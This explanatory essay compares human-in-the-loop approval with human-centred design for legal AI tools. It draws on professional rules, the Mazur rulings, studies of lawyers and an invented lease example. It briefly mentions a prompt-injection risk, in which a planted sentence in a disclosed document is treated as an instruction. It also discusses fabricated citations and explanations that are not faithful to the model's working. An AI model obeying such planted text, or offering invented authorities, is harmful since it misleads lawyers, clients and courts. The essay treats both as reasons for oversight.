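# Human-in-the-loop and human-centred design in legal AI: who decides, and what the tool must show them

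## Two ways to put a lawyer in charge of an AI tool

Human-in-the-loop and human-centred design are two approaches to keeping a lawyer or judge in charge of AI-assisted legal work. Both start from the fact that, under professional and court rules, the lawyer is responsible for the result, whatever software produced the draft. This leaves open whether the lawyer's approval is enough, or whether developers must also build the tool so that the lawyer can judge the output, with reasons to test, sources to check and a practical way to reject it.

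An arrangement is human-in-the-loop when a person must review or approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. The checkpoint is the single point in the workflow where that person approves, edits or rejects the finished output, as when a partner reads an AI-drafted supply contract before sending it to the client. Human-centred design means starting with the decision the user has to make and building the tool to supply the information that decision needs. A designer working this way first asks what the partner has to decide about the contract, such as which terms the client can accept, and then what belongs on the screen. In both approaches, someone makes a final determination, which is the act that settles a legal question for a given purpose, such as giving advice, filing a document or issuing a judgment.

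*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) draws a similar contrast with examples from finance. In fraud detection, a system flags suspicious transactions and people confirm the flags. In investment advice, the system supplies market analyses and a human adviser uses them to decide the strategy.

A firm can use both approaches, since a tool designed around the lawyer's decision may still end in a compulsory sign-off. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) treats the human in the loop as one part of human-centred AI and widens the "loop" to include requirements, design, deployment and governance. Wehnert's *Building Applications with Purpose* (2025) gives an example of such design in TENJI, a legal search tool. It uses plain keyword search, partly because users can see why a result came up, and lets them follow citations from one legal document to the next. *Interface Design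 to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) offers another example, with prototypes that retrieve and re-display existing text without generating any, because the difference between "will" and "shall" can matter in a legal document. People dispute whether a sign-off is sufficient without such design.

Loose use of the phrase "human-in-the-loop" hides that dispute. Avvoka, which sells document-drafting software, applies it to lawyers who write the templates and decision trees that a program later uses to assemble documents. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research tools, applies it to a lawyer's control throughout the workflow. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the confusion partly to the phrase's separate roots in aviation, where the human was there to prevent unintended harm, in autonomous weapons, where the human authorised consequential actions, and in machine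 learning, where the human's responses helped to train the model. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare indiscriminate talk of loops to greenwashing because it puts a system in the best light and obscures what the person in it does.

Baum and Laux (2026) try to clarify the terms in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. As *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) explains their distinction, a person is *in* the loop when the process cannot produce an output without them, and *on* the loop when the process would run anyway but they can prevent, change or override the output. On this account, oversight is a form of being on the loop. A lawyer is therefore in the loop if the software waits for their click, whether or not they could spot a mistake. If "in the loop" covered every kind of human involvement, there would be nothing to argue about, so the argument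 needs the narrow sense, in which a person approves output before it takes effect.

### What the tools do in late 2026, and who uses them

*Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) sorts legal AI by who uses it (a judge, a lawyer or a member of the public) and by whether it serves a task or a judgment. Tasks include legal research, reviewing large sets of documents for relevance, summarising and drafting. Judgments are conclusions, such as that a client could probably take some action without breaking the law, or that the petitioner wins. The sorting matters because some errors do much more harm than others. A partner may catch a bad summary, much as they would catch a junior's, but a defendant can lose money or liberty because of a bad ruling.

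The products now on sale cover most of the tasks. Microsoft released Copilot for Legal on 15 October 2026. Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal, Becoming the Fourth AI Giant*, counts it as the fourth dedicated legal product from a major AI company in five months, after Anthropic's in May, Google's in August and OpenAI's in September. All four combine legal skills or agents with connections to the specialist products that lawyers already use. Copilot proposes contract changes as ordinary tracked edits in Word, which the lawyer can accept or refuse. Microsoft reported that more than 1,800 users of an early version generated nearly 100,000 edits and kept about seven in ten. Users therefore refused many suggestions, but the figure does not establish whether they refused the right ones.

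The newer products also include agents, which carry out multi-step jobs with little instruction along the way. Copilot can work through emails, meeting records and files to build a chronology of a case or track deadlines across a portfolio of contracts. Amazon's agents, described on 30 November in *Amazon Web Services rolls out AI agents for lawyers* (Li, 2026), pull information from a firm's existing systems and prepare drafts and analyses for a lawyer to review. Amazon stresses that lawyers still sign off on certain decisions, such as whether to accept a proposed term or whether a document is privileged (protected from disclosure to the other side), and it supplies audit trails and permission controls to help them. Agents make the lawyer's review more important, because by the time a lawyer reads a finished chronology, the agent has already selected which emails went into it.

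*Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* (Blake, 2026) summarises a Best Lawyers report in which 28% of US firms with 20 or more lawyers said they had fully implemented generative AI (AI that produces text or other content) across several practice areas, up from 11% a year earlier. Among firms with 150 or more lawyers, 95% have clear policies on using AI in client matters, compared with 26% of solo practitioners, who also usually have no colleague in the office to check the output.

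Judges have been slower to adopt AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 US federal judges, of whom 112 responded. More than 60% of respondents had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, followed by document review at 15.5%. Fewer than 5% used AI to inform or make decisions, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. These numbers are rough because only 22% of the judges responded, and those embarrassed by the subject could ignore the email.

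Some tools go as far as recommending an outcome. Courts in several countries have used risk assessment tools, which give judges a score estimating how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (Gültekin-Várkonyi, 2025) reports that China's "Smart Courts" predict decisions, search case law and process documents. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes work with court staff in Los Angeles on a "Default Assistant" for debt cases in which the creditor asks to win because the defendant never responded. The court's research attorneys have about four minutes per case to verify over a dozen statutory requirements, in files that average about 55 pages. The assistant recommends a finding on each requirement, cites the passages that support it, and leaves the decision to the attorneys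 and judges.

Arbitrators, the private judges whom parties to a dispute agree to use, have a tool that goes further, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*. It handles construction disputes decided on documents alone, and only when both sides opt in. The parties check its summaries of their claims. A human arbitrator then edits its summaries of the key issues, comments on its analysis of them, and receives a draft award to revise and issue. The parties never see that draft. The association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (2025) calls this structure "human-in-the-loop" and makes the human arbitrator responsible for detecting and correcting the system's errors. Because the arbitrator steps in at several stages, the structure is more than a checkpoint. How much a decision-maker may rely on such help is now an unsettled legal question. Law360's *AI Use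 In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI.

### How a language model writes, and why it can invent a case

Most of the newer tools run on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous amount of text. Given the text so far, the model calculates how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, picks one, adds it, and repeats. Further training makes the results more useful and accurate, but the basic procedure doesn't include looking anything up.

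Fabricated citations are references, produced by a language model, to cases, statutes or quotations that do not exist. They arise because legal citations have a very regular form (two party names, a volume number, an abbreviated series of law reports, a page, a year). A model that has learned the form can fill it in with likely-looking parts whether or not any court decided such a case. A fabricated citation reads like a real one, so a reviewer has to look it up to tell whether the source exists.

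The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The tool searches a database for passages that match the question, gives the best matches to the model with the question, and has the model write an answer, usually with links. The model no longer has to produce citations from learned patterns alone, and the lawyer can open the linked sources. Errors remain possible at each step. Koenecke and colleagues point out that a case may closely match the words of a query but be useless because a later decision overruled it. The model may also misdescribe a passage that the search correctly found. The search can miss relevant material too. Alex Smith of the legal software company iManage told the Law Gazette that AI models may lack access to all the relevant case law, and that a lawyer who does not go back to the original citation cannot tell what is missing. The Default Assistant follows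 a stricter sequence, in which it selects quotations from the case file and verifies them before using them to write its explanation.

Human reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to stop looking for such evidence. The resulting error is overreliance, which means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong. Worledge and colleagues observe that the worst case is a user who accepts a mistaken recommendation on a question they would have got right alone.

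### Reasons, sources and the power to reject

Three properties of a tool affect whether its user can resist that tendency, and people often confuse them. An imaginary debt case shows how they differ. Under the California rules that the Default Assistant applies, a debt buyer must sue within four years of the last payment. Suppose a similar assistant recommends refusing judgment because the debt buyer sued too late.

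Explainability is the degree to which a tool gives reasons for its output that its user can understand and test. Here the tool gives the last payment as March 2019 and the filing as June 2023, more than four years later. The attorney can check the subtraction, and it is correct.

Traceability is the ability to follow each statement in an output back to its source and to the steps that produced it. For example, an attorney clicks on "March 2019", the tool's date for the last payment, and sees that the highlighted row of the account statement records an interest charge. The last actual payment, a few lines down, came in August 2019, so the creditor sued in time.

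An override is a user's decision to reject or change what the tool recommends. For example, an attorney who disagrees with the tool can mark a requirement as met, and the file then goes to the judge with the attorney's finding in place of the tool's.

The explanation in this story was clear and testable but wrong, and only the link to the source revealed the error. In other cases, a judge may be formally free to disregard a risk score but unable to see what raised it. *JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for readers without legal training that links each AI-written interpretation to passages of the court's judgment, because a fluent explanation may be easy to absorb but hard to verify.

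Links of that kind lead back to the source but do not show the steps inside the model. A model's own explanation of those steps may be plausible without being faithful, meaning that it may not report what actually produced the output. Worledge and colleagues cite research by Turpin and others (2023) showing this, and it is one reason they chose to have their assistant quote the case file.

### Three positions and five disputed points

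Supporters of required approval hold that the essential safeguard is a qualified person who reviews the output before it takes effect and takes responsibility for it afterwards. Supporters of human-centred design reply that reviewers cannot do that job unless the tool shows them the information they need to decide. There is also a case for giving each task wholly to a person or wholly to a machine, so that nobody has to check a machine's work on a shared task.

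These positions differ on five points. The first is factual: whether lawyers catch a tool's errors, and at what stage of the work AI helps them. The second is whether the tool should show highlights in the original text, summaries, explanations or arguments. The third is whether anyone can trace a tool's reasoning. The fourth is when the power to override is real, and the fifth is who should make the final decision.

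## The case for requiring human approval

The argument for compulsory approval starts from responsibility. Nobody can sue a language model, fine it or strike it off, so when AI-assisted work goes wrong, the client and the court need a person who answers for it. If a named lawyer has to approve the work before it takes effect, everyone knows in advance who that person is. The rule is simple to state, and an auditor can check compliance by looking for a name and a date on the file. It also still applies when the technology changes, because it puts a duty on the lawyer and assumes nothing about how the software works.

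One technological reason to require human approval is that software fails, and people can make it fail on purpose. For example, an opponent might plant a sentence in a disclosed document that the model treats as an instruction. A model can also run as its developers intended and still produce something its users did not expect. A reviewer who notices that a result is bad can stop it without knowing which of these problems caused it.

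The legal reasons are stronger. The law places duties on persons, and software is not a legal person, so someone has to take responsibility for the output before a client can enforce a duty of care or a court can enforce a duty of candour. Courts also need a judge's approval because a judgment's authority over the parties comes from the state-appointed judge who gives it. A ruling that no judge had adopted would lack that authority, however good its reasoning.

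Requiring human approval also has psychological appeal. People are generally more comfortable with a decision when a human oversees it, and some would accept more errors in exchange for having someone to blame. Approval also appeals as the middle option between refusing AI and handing the work over to it, much as shoppers often choose the middle-priced of three models. These are weak reasons to require approval, because an arrangement can reassure people without making anything safer. Reassurance matters more in the courts, which depend on losing parties accepting the result.

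### What American lawyers must supervise

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states adapt into their own binding rules. Under Rule 5.1, partners and other managing lawyers must make reasonable efforts to set up measures that give reasonable assurance that the firm's lawyers follow the rules. A lawyer who directly supervises another has a similar duty. The supervisor is also responsible for the other lawyer's breach if the supervisor ordered it, knowingly ratified it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage but took no reasonable action.

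Rule 5.3 applies the same structure to nonlawyers who work for a lawyer, such as paralegals and outside contractors. In 2012 the ABA changed the rule's title from "nonlawyer assistants" to "nonlawyer assistance", which makes the rule easier to apply to services and software as well as staff.

The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies these rules to generative AI. It tells managing lawyers to set clear policies on permitted uses, and supervisors to make sure that lawyers and staff are trained and follow the policies. It also warns lawyers against relying solely on a tool for work that calls for professional judgement. How much they should check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate against the originals need not read every contract in the set, but is still responsible for all of the work.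 Before submitting a court filing, the lawyer must review the analysis and citations and correct any errors. The opinion is advisory, though it shows how the profession's main national body interprets its own rules.

### Mazur and the limits of prior approval

English judges reached a similar position in 2026, in a case about human employees. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves certain work, including the "conduct of litigation", for authorised people such as solicitors. Anyone else who does this work commits an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. In *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, a law firm had hired a second firm to recover more than £50,000 in unpaid fees from two former clients, and an unauthorised employee of the second firm had done much of the work.

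In September 2025 Mr Justice Sheldon held in the High Court that an unauthorised employee could support a solicitor who was conducting litigation, but could not conduct it, even under a solicitor's supervision. For years, many firms had let experienced clerks start routine debt and injury claims under such supervision.

On appeal the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, first argued for what the court called "universal prior approval". An employee could draft a claim form, but a solicitor had to approve it before anyone issued it. This applied in every case, even if the deadline for suing was about to pass and nobody could reach the solicitor. This is a human-in-the-loop rule in the strict sense, with an employee in place of the machine. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, suggested an exception for simple claims under rigorous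 systems, such as flow charts that told staff exactly what to do and when to ask for help. It accepted that some claims would then begin without the solicitor's knowledge. By the end of the hearing the Law Society had adopted the exception, in effect abandoning its rule.

On 31 March 2026, the Court of Appeal overturned the High Court in *CILEX and others v Mazur and others*. Sir Colin Birss read the statutory phrase "conduct of litigation" as meaning the tasks, and "carry on" as meaning to direct, control and take responsibility for them. An employee may therefore perform any of the tasks on behalf of an authorised individual, who remains responsible and must provide proper direction, management, supervision and control. How much control is proper depends on the work. Some steps will need approval beforehand, while in routine matters regular meetings and sampling the employee's files may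 be enough. For Lady Justice Andrews, the question was whether the employee is "in truth" acting on the authorised person's behalf. The legal executives' institute, which brought the appeal, conceded that the employee might not be. A solicitor could still be taking responsibility for the litigation during a week's holiday, but not during a year's sabbatical.

The judgment draws on a long line of cases about clerks. In *Myers v Elman* (1940), a solicitor who was away from his office for weeks at a time had left a case to his unqualified managing clerk. The House of Lords ordered him to pay the other side's costs personally. Lord Atkin said it made no difference to the court or the other litigants whether the solicitor or his clerk had done the work.

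If courts extend this reasoning from clerks to software, one authorised person will answer for everything, which is what matters most to supporters of approval. English law does not also require that person to approve each step before it takes effect, though supporters often assume it does.

The SRA (2026) then rewrote its guidance, and the version published on 12 June is 24 pages long, up from nine, as Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* reports. Under the SRA's *Effective supervision*, a solicitor can show direction and control by giving instructions on each matter, or by setting a standard process that refers anything unusual to the supervisor. Checking a small sample of files may be enough for low-risk, standardised work, as long as it includes files the employee did not ask the supervisor to look at. One of the guidance's model firms handles minor road-accident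 claims. Its staff write to medical experts and summarise their reports, while the solicitor decides whether each report is adequate and whether it helps the claim.

Another of its fictional examples could easily have been about AI. A conveyancing firm's paralegals advised clients from a detailed template. The property developer changed its standard lease, nobody updated the template, and the paralegals did not realise they had to read the leases as well. The supervising partner looked at their work only when one of them brought her a hard question. The paralegals gave wrong advice for more than five years, and the disciplinary tribunal fined the firm £15,000.

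The guidance on AI itself is brief. It calls for "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement" and for an authorised individual to keep ultimate responsibility, but does not specify whether sampling is enough for AI output, as it can be for a paralegal's work. The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice of 17 August, is firmer about court documents. It states that solicitors should be assured that every case they cite is genuine, relevant and verifiable, and that reliance on an AI tool would not be a suitable defence for a false citation. The SRA had received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing in the year to July, according to the Law Gazette. The English and ABA positions are therefore much the same, with a check on every authority that goes to court and a level of review that varies for other work.

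### An arbitrator who signs the machine's draft

The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator requires human approval of a decision that binds the parties. The association launched it on 3 November 2025, after training it on about 1,400 of its own construction cases that arbitrators had decided on documents alone and refining it with expert-labelled examples.

*The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, a June 2026 statement by the American Arbitration Association, describes the human role as central and says that the arbitrator remains responsible for the final award. The parties can check the AI's summaries of their claims and comment on its account of the whole case, which includes a timeline and a list of the key issues. They then take no further part until the arbitrator has edited the AI's work on the issues and its draft, and signed the award.

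So far, the tool handles only documents-only construction disputes between two parties with uncomplicated facts. The association says that more types of dispute may follow. It also sells a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding decision to use in planning or settlement talks.

The American Arbitration Association reports that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less. It has published no figures on how often, or how much, arbitrators change the draft award, so outsiders have only its word that the arbitrator's judgement affects the result. Even with such figures, a low rate of changes could mean either that the drafts are good or that arbitrators approve them without proper scrutiny. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, worries that arbitrators could drift from reasoning through a case to validating a decision after the fact. Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler, two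 lawyers writing in Law360 (2025), think the arbitrator's review will reassure courts, but they also expect losing parties to argue that the arbitrator did not exercise independent judgement. A record of the arbitrator's edits would be the obvious evidence for either side.

### How much the person can change

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses computability theory to distinguish several things that approval can mean. In that theory, an oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source called the oracle, and continue with the answer. Here the AI system is the program and the person is the oracle. A question counts as a "real query" if the possible answers send the program down different paths, and those paths do not all lead to the same set of possible outputs. The power to halt the program with no output does not count.

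In trivial monitoring, the system asks the person no real questions. The person can let the output through or stop it, but the program computes the same function whoever is watching. In an endpoint action, the system asks exactly one question and returns the person's answer as its final output. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction, in which a program turns a whole problem into a single question for an oracle, here the person. In an involved interaction, or Turing reduction, the system asks more than one question, with no limit fixed in advance, and each question can depend on earlier answers.

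Chiodo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a route planner. A driver might accept or refuse a single route, choose from several, or work with the planner from the start on when to leave and where to stop. In legal work, a checkpoint can be trivial monitoring, if a partner can only approve or refuse an AI-drafted contract, or an endpoint action, if the partner can rewrite it before it goes out. The AI Arbitrator looks more like an involved interaction, if the arbitrator's edits to the issues change the analysis and draft that follow.

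From this scheme they argue for a trade-off between explaining a system and attributing responsibility for what it does. Each time the system asks the person a real question, it reveals something about what it is doing at that point, which breaks one large black box into several smaller ones. An involved interaction is therefore easier to explain, but responsibility is harder to attribute afterwards, because the person's answers shape the machine's next steps, which shape the next questions. Even a full log may not show which answer caused the harm. With a single approval at the end, the machine's work stays opaque, but the person clearly made two decisions, first to use the tool and then to use its output.

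This helps the case for approval, but less than it first appears to. The formal definitions are precise, but Chiodo and colleagues do not derive the trade-off from them. They argue for it in prose, on the premise that a longer chain of human and machine steps makes blame harder to assign. They call the trade-off unavoidable, but their argument does not establish that.

The model also treats the person as a fixed function that supplies answers. "Fixed" means only that the developer cannot control what the person will say, so the person may still be wrong, tired or inconsistent. But the three categories describe what a person's answers could change, and take no account of whether the person has the time or knowledge to give good ones. For example, answering twenty yes-or-no questions can be formally equivalent to choosing from a list of 2^20 (1,048,576) contracts, though nobody could read that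 list. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add a separate list of ways such arrangements fail, from fatigue to badly designed screens.

*Mazur* also suggests that the trade-off matters less in law firms than elsewhere. The solicitor in *Myers v Elman* had to pay although his clerk had done the work, and the court did not need to measure each man's contribution. Where a rule names the responsible person in advance, a long exchange with a machine does not obscure who answers to the client, though it may well obscure how the firm and the software company should divide the loss. A firm could therefore choose an involved interaction and keep its named lawyer, which is close to what Chiodo and colleagues recommend. They favour more human involvement, partly because they think European oversight duties demand it, and they warn courts against making the person in the loop a scapegoat.

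### The lawyer as a fuse

Akber Datoo, a member of the Law Society's council who runs a legal technology company, objects to relying on human approval. He compares the lawyer to a fuse, which does not direct the current in a circuit and is there to fail when something goes wrong. Control over legal work is now spread among paralegals, outside providers and AI systems, but courts still hold the person named on the document responsible. If software chooses the next procedural step, writes the pleading and triggers the filing, and a solicitor gives it only a nominal check, the solicitor takes the blame for a process they did not run. Software companies may prefer this arrangement because they can blame the human approver when their product fails.

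Chiodo and colleagues describe a case from March 2018, when an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a pedestrian. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to classify her correctly. It first warned the human operator 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as long as a human takes to react. The operator was partly at fault because she was looking down, allegedly at a phone, but criminal and civil liability fell on her and not on the company.

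*Mazur* provides a reply, which Datoo largely accepts. The Court of Appeal required real direction, management, supervision and control, so a signature alone is not enough. A solicitor who approves whatever the software produces without scrutiny is in much the same position as the one on a year's sabbatical. On this reading, a firm that uses its lawyers only to take the blame when the software fails is already breaking the rules, and the remedy is to enforce them.

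The reply is good but incomplete, because *Mazur* was about people. The SRA says it will consider action where an unauthorised person is in practice deciding strategy or making the substantive decisions in a case. If software makes those decisions, there may be no such person to pursue, and the SRA would have to proceed against the solicitor or the firm. Datoo points out that the 2007 Act does not specify when an AI system stops being a lawyer's tool and starts, in substance, to run part of the litigation.

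It is also hard to tell from outside whether the person approving a document has real control over it. Rafael Patron, writing in Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026), imagines a partner who receives a trainee's AI-drafted note on whether a claim is out of time. The partner confirms that all six authorities are genuine, finds the conclusion convincing and signs, without testing whether the note applies the right rule to the facts. A note written by the trainee would usually have shown where the trainee was unsure, but the AI's draft reads as finished throughout. Patron proposes that firms match the depth of review to the consequences of a mistake, which fits the Court of Appeal's sliding scale. A covering letter would get an ordinary read against the file, and a note that decides whether a client sues would get much closer scrutiny.

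Meeting Datoo's objection also makes the approval rule less simple. An auditor can find the partner's signature on the limitation note in seconds, but the signature looks the same whether or not the partner tested the reasoning. The firm would have to show that the partner had time to test the note, understood the tool well enough to question it and could have sent the note back. That takes much more than a name and a date, but it is possible because the SRA already expects firms to keep evidence of their supervision arrangements and the reasons for them.

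## The case for designing the tool around the lawyer's decision

A law firm can give a partner plenty of time to review an AI-drafted note and keep careful records of the review, but the partner may still lack the information needed to test the note. The argument for human-centred design is that a checkpoint ensures that a person looks at the output, but not that they have the information their legal decision requires. The tool's designer therefore has a duty to supply that information.

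A partner deciding whether a claim is out of time needs to know when the limitation period began, which rule the note applied and whether any authority supports the opposite conclusion.

*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's court rules and guidance on AI, supports the second step. It separates errors of commission from errors of omission. Errors of commission, such as a fabricated citation or a misquoted source, appear in the output, so a lawyer can check them against a legal database. An error of omission, such as a binding decision that the tool missed, isn't visible in the output, and a lawyer can find it only by redoing the work. Williams concludes that, for omissions, reviewing the output cannot discharge the lawyer's duty, even in principle.

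A partner who has cited the leading case for twenty years may notice when an AI tool leaves it out. But this only works in fields the partner knows well, and lawyers also use AI to orient themselves in fields they don't know.

A signed certificate does not ensure a good review. Under a model rule that New York judges may adopt, signing a filing certifies that the signer has carefully reviewed any AI-assisted content. Williams points out that the certificate settles who is responsible, but the quality of the review depends on failure rates that nobody has measured. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed documents containing invented material even though the firm's written rules required an independent check of AI output.

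The third step is the most open to challenge, because the information could come from somewhere else. A lawyer could repeat the research, or a firm could train its staff to look harder. Williams responds to the same problem differently, and wants researchers to measure how often each tool fails at each legal task. The step is strongest for information that only the developer can provide, such as which folders the software searched or which date it started counting from. A lawyer can find contrary authorities without the tool's help, so the case for putting that duty on the developer is that the search would use up much of the time the tool saved.

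European lawmakers have already put duties of this kind on developers. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree, 2022) traces them from the EU's 2016 data protection regulation, which requires data protection "by design", to the 2021 proposal for an AI Act. The proposal required providers of high-risk systems, including systems used in the administration of justice, to design for human oversight.

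### From cameras and pain pumps to legal search

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman contributed much to the idea of human-centred AI. Since 1978, engineers had ranked automated systems on a ten-level list by Sheridan and Verplank. At level 1 the computer offers no assistance, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, which makes the approval a checkpoint. People who design with this list in mind tend to assume that more automation always means less human control.

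In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) replaces the single list with separate scales for automation and human control, and argues that a good design can score high on both. A phone camera sets focus and exposure and corrects for shaking hands, but it also previews the picture and lets the photographer tap the screen to focus elsewhere. In his proposed hospital pain pump, the patient squeezes a trigger to ask for more medicine, and the machine works out a suitable dose, prevents an overdose and gives information on why limits matter.

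Shneiderman wants human control to be limited in some applications. An airbag has to open before anyone could approve it, and too much human control lets people make deadly mistakes, which is why aircraft have interlocks that stop pilots from reversing the engines in flight. He places legal advice in a middle group of applications, where mistakes are serious but there may be time to reflect on a recommendation, probe it further or consult colleagues. His design principles include letting users revise what they asked for, keeping the relevant objects in view, and making actions quick and reversible.

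The comparison with cameras is imperfect, because a photographer can see at once that a picture is blurred, but a lawyer may not learn for years that advice was wrong. A legal tool therefore has to show more of its working than a camera does.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes "evaluative AI", in which the user chooses which hypotheses to examine and the tool supplies evidence for and against each. Most decision-support tools instead recommend an answer and then justify it.

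Wehnert combined human-centred design and human-centred AI for legal technology in a 2025 talk. In her method, developers study the setting, write down what users require, build and test something, and repeat these steps until it meets the requirements. This process led to TENJI's plain keyword search, after law researchers said they valued explainable results because they wanted to be sure they had found every relevant document. Law students who tried the first prototype also needed the original rules and cases it cited.

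### What the developer owes the user

A tool designed around the lawyer's decision needs to show the question it answered, because a sound answer to a similar question is easy to accept by mistake. It needs to show the facts the answer assumes, since the client's file may contradict them, and the authorities for and against the answer, because the lawyer's opponent will look for those against it. It also needs to show which point the answer most depends on, so that the lawyer can focus their limited checking time there.

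The fifth item is a list of what the tool did not search, which is the closest a developer can come to showing what the tool missed. Lawyers have reason to want this list. For *Lexplorer*, Fürst, Fischer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 people who work with EU law, ten of them academics, and found that they generally did not trust legal databases to be complete. The interviewees often could not tell whether they had found everything, and stopped when their results were complete enough by the standards of their field.

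Such a list can only cover gaps that somebody knows about. It can include a folder the software skipped, but not a case the software retrieved and wrongly treated as irrelevant. The list therefore reduces Williams's problem without solving it.

The last item is a way to change an assumption and rerun the analysis. Without this, a lawyer who spots a wrong fact can correct the sentence that contains it but can't easily see what else in the answer depended on that fact.

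Williams's argument is a reason to add a seventh item, the tool's error rate on this kind of task. Developers can't yet give a reliable figure, because existing studies cover particular tools at single points in time, use different methods and do not measure how easily a reviewer would catch each error.

### An invented example: the emailed notice

This example is invented and its law is simplified. A company rents a warehouse for £5,000 a month. Clause 22 of the lease lets the company leave on six months' written notice, posted to the landlord's registered office. On 3 March the company's office manager emails the landlord to say the company will leave on 30 September. On 20 March the company's solicitor gives an AI tool the lease and the email, and asks for a letter to the landlord about the move.

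A checkpoint tool shows a finished letter and an "approve" button. The letter refers to the notice of 3 March, confirms that the lease will end on 30 September and asks for a date for the final inspection. Every date matches the documents, and there are no citations to check. The solicitor corrects a comma and approves the letter. If the landlord waits until 30 September to object that nobody posted the notice, the company has to start again and pay £30,000 in rent for the extra six months.

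A human-centred tool holds back the letter and first displays this:

- Question answered: has the company validly ended the lease from 30 September?
- Answer: probably not.
- Facts assumed: the email is the only notice; the landlord has not agreed to accept notice by email; the landlord's registered office is the address printed in the lease.
- Authorities against the company: decisions that hold tenants strictly to the method of notice in the lease.
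- Authorities for the company: decisions in which a landlord treated a defective notice as good and could not object later.
- The answer turns on: whether an emailed notice counts when clause 22 requires a posted one.
- Not searched: the landlord's replies to the email, any later changes to the lease, the public register of companies.

Beside each assumed fact is a button to edit it and rerun the analysis.

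Instead of simply approving a letter, the solicitor asks the client whether the landlord ever replied, and learns that it did not. She changes the first assumption to say that a second notice will arrive by post on 24 March. When she reruns the tool, the answer becomes "probably yes", because six months from that date ends on 24 September. The tool also gives 30 March as the last safe day for the notice to arrive. Before posting the notice, she checks the companies register, since the tool had not, and finds that the landlord moved its registered office last year. She posts the second notice to the new address that afternoon.

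The checkpoint tool gave the solicitor no reason to open clause 22 ahead of any other, though a competent solicitor might well have read it anyway. Software that can identify the problem with the email would sometimes not write such a bad letter in the first place. But the list of assumptions can help even when the software has missed the problem. If the screen had shown only "assumed: the company gave valid notice on 3 March", the solicitor would still have known what to check.

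The display can also do harm. If the software had wrongly recorded that the company posted the notice, a tidy list of facts might have reassured her more than the letter alone did, unless she followed the link to the email.

### What lawyers say they need

Lawyers' accounts support several items on the list. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI*, interviewed 18 non-litigation lawyers for 45 to 60 minutes each about fact verification, mostly in Chinese practice. Fact verification means establishing that the facts behind a deal, a regulatory filing or an opinion are true. For example, a lawyer might have to find out who really owns a company whose registered shareholders hold their shares for someone else.

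Fourteen of the 18 complained that the public records they need are scattered across many platforms. One said she can't tell whether a missing record does not exist or the platform has not published it yet. Many already used AI for drafting, for summaries and for an overview of unfamiliar industries. Participants were wary of using it for verification, and 15 said that their legal accountability makes even small AI errors serious. They described checking each of the tool's citations against the original, which could take longer than verifying by hand.

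The lawyers made specific requests. One asked that any statement about a company's shareholders come with a dated screenshot of the official register and a link to it. Another wanted a map linking each legal issue to the facts and then to the legal basis, with the full text one click away. A third wanted the tool to rate its sources, for example by marking information from an official website as 99% credible. Such ratings are risky because a high percentage could encourage automation bias, and thirteen of the lawyers said that even publicly disclosed information may be arranged to look favourable.

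Based on these interviews, Han and colleagues recommend that tools mark which statements they inferred and which they copied from a document. They also recommend that lawyers confirm any structure the tool proposes for the evidence before the tool applies it, and that lawyers be able to return to the material as it was before the AI reorganised it. These recommendations are similar to the items on assumed facts and reruns.

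The study gives only moderate support to the design argument, though. Only seven of the 18 lawyers stressed transparency, while nine wanted AI to take over more of the preparatory work. One named "human-in-the-loop" as the model that suits her profession. These counts may understate how many lawyers held each view, because people in an open interview may not mention everything they want. One of the researchers recruited the first lawyers through social media, who then invited colleagues. Thirteen of the lawyers had two years' experience or less. They described their own habits, which may differ from what they do when a deal has to close that night.

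In a smaller study, *Designing Human-AI System for Legal Research*, Guan, Zou and colleagues (2025) asked five legal practitioners in China, most of them junior, to talk through a search for precedents as they carried it out, and then interviewed them. The participants moved back and forth between choosing search terms, reading cases and taking notes. Because courts use different words for the same thing, a lawyer looking for disputes over a "year-end bonus" had to search again for "annual performance bonus". One participant switched between her browser and a text editor seven times to refine a single note.

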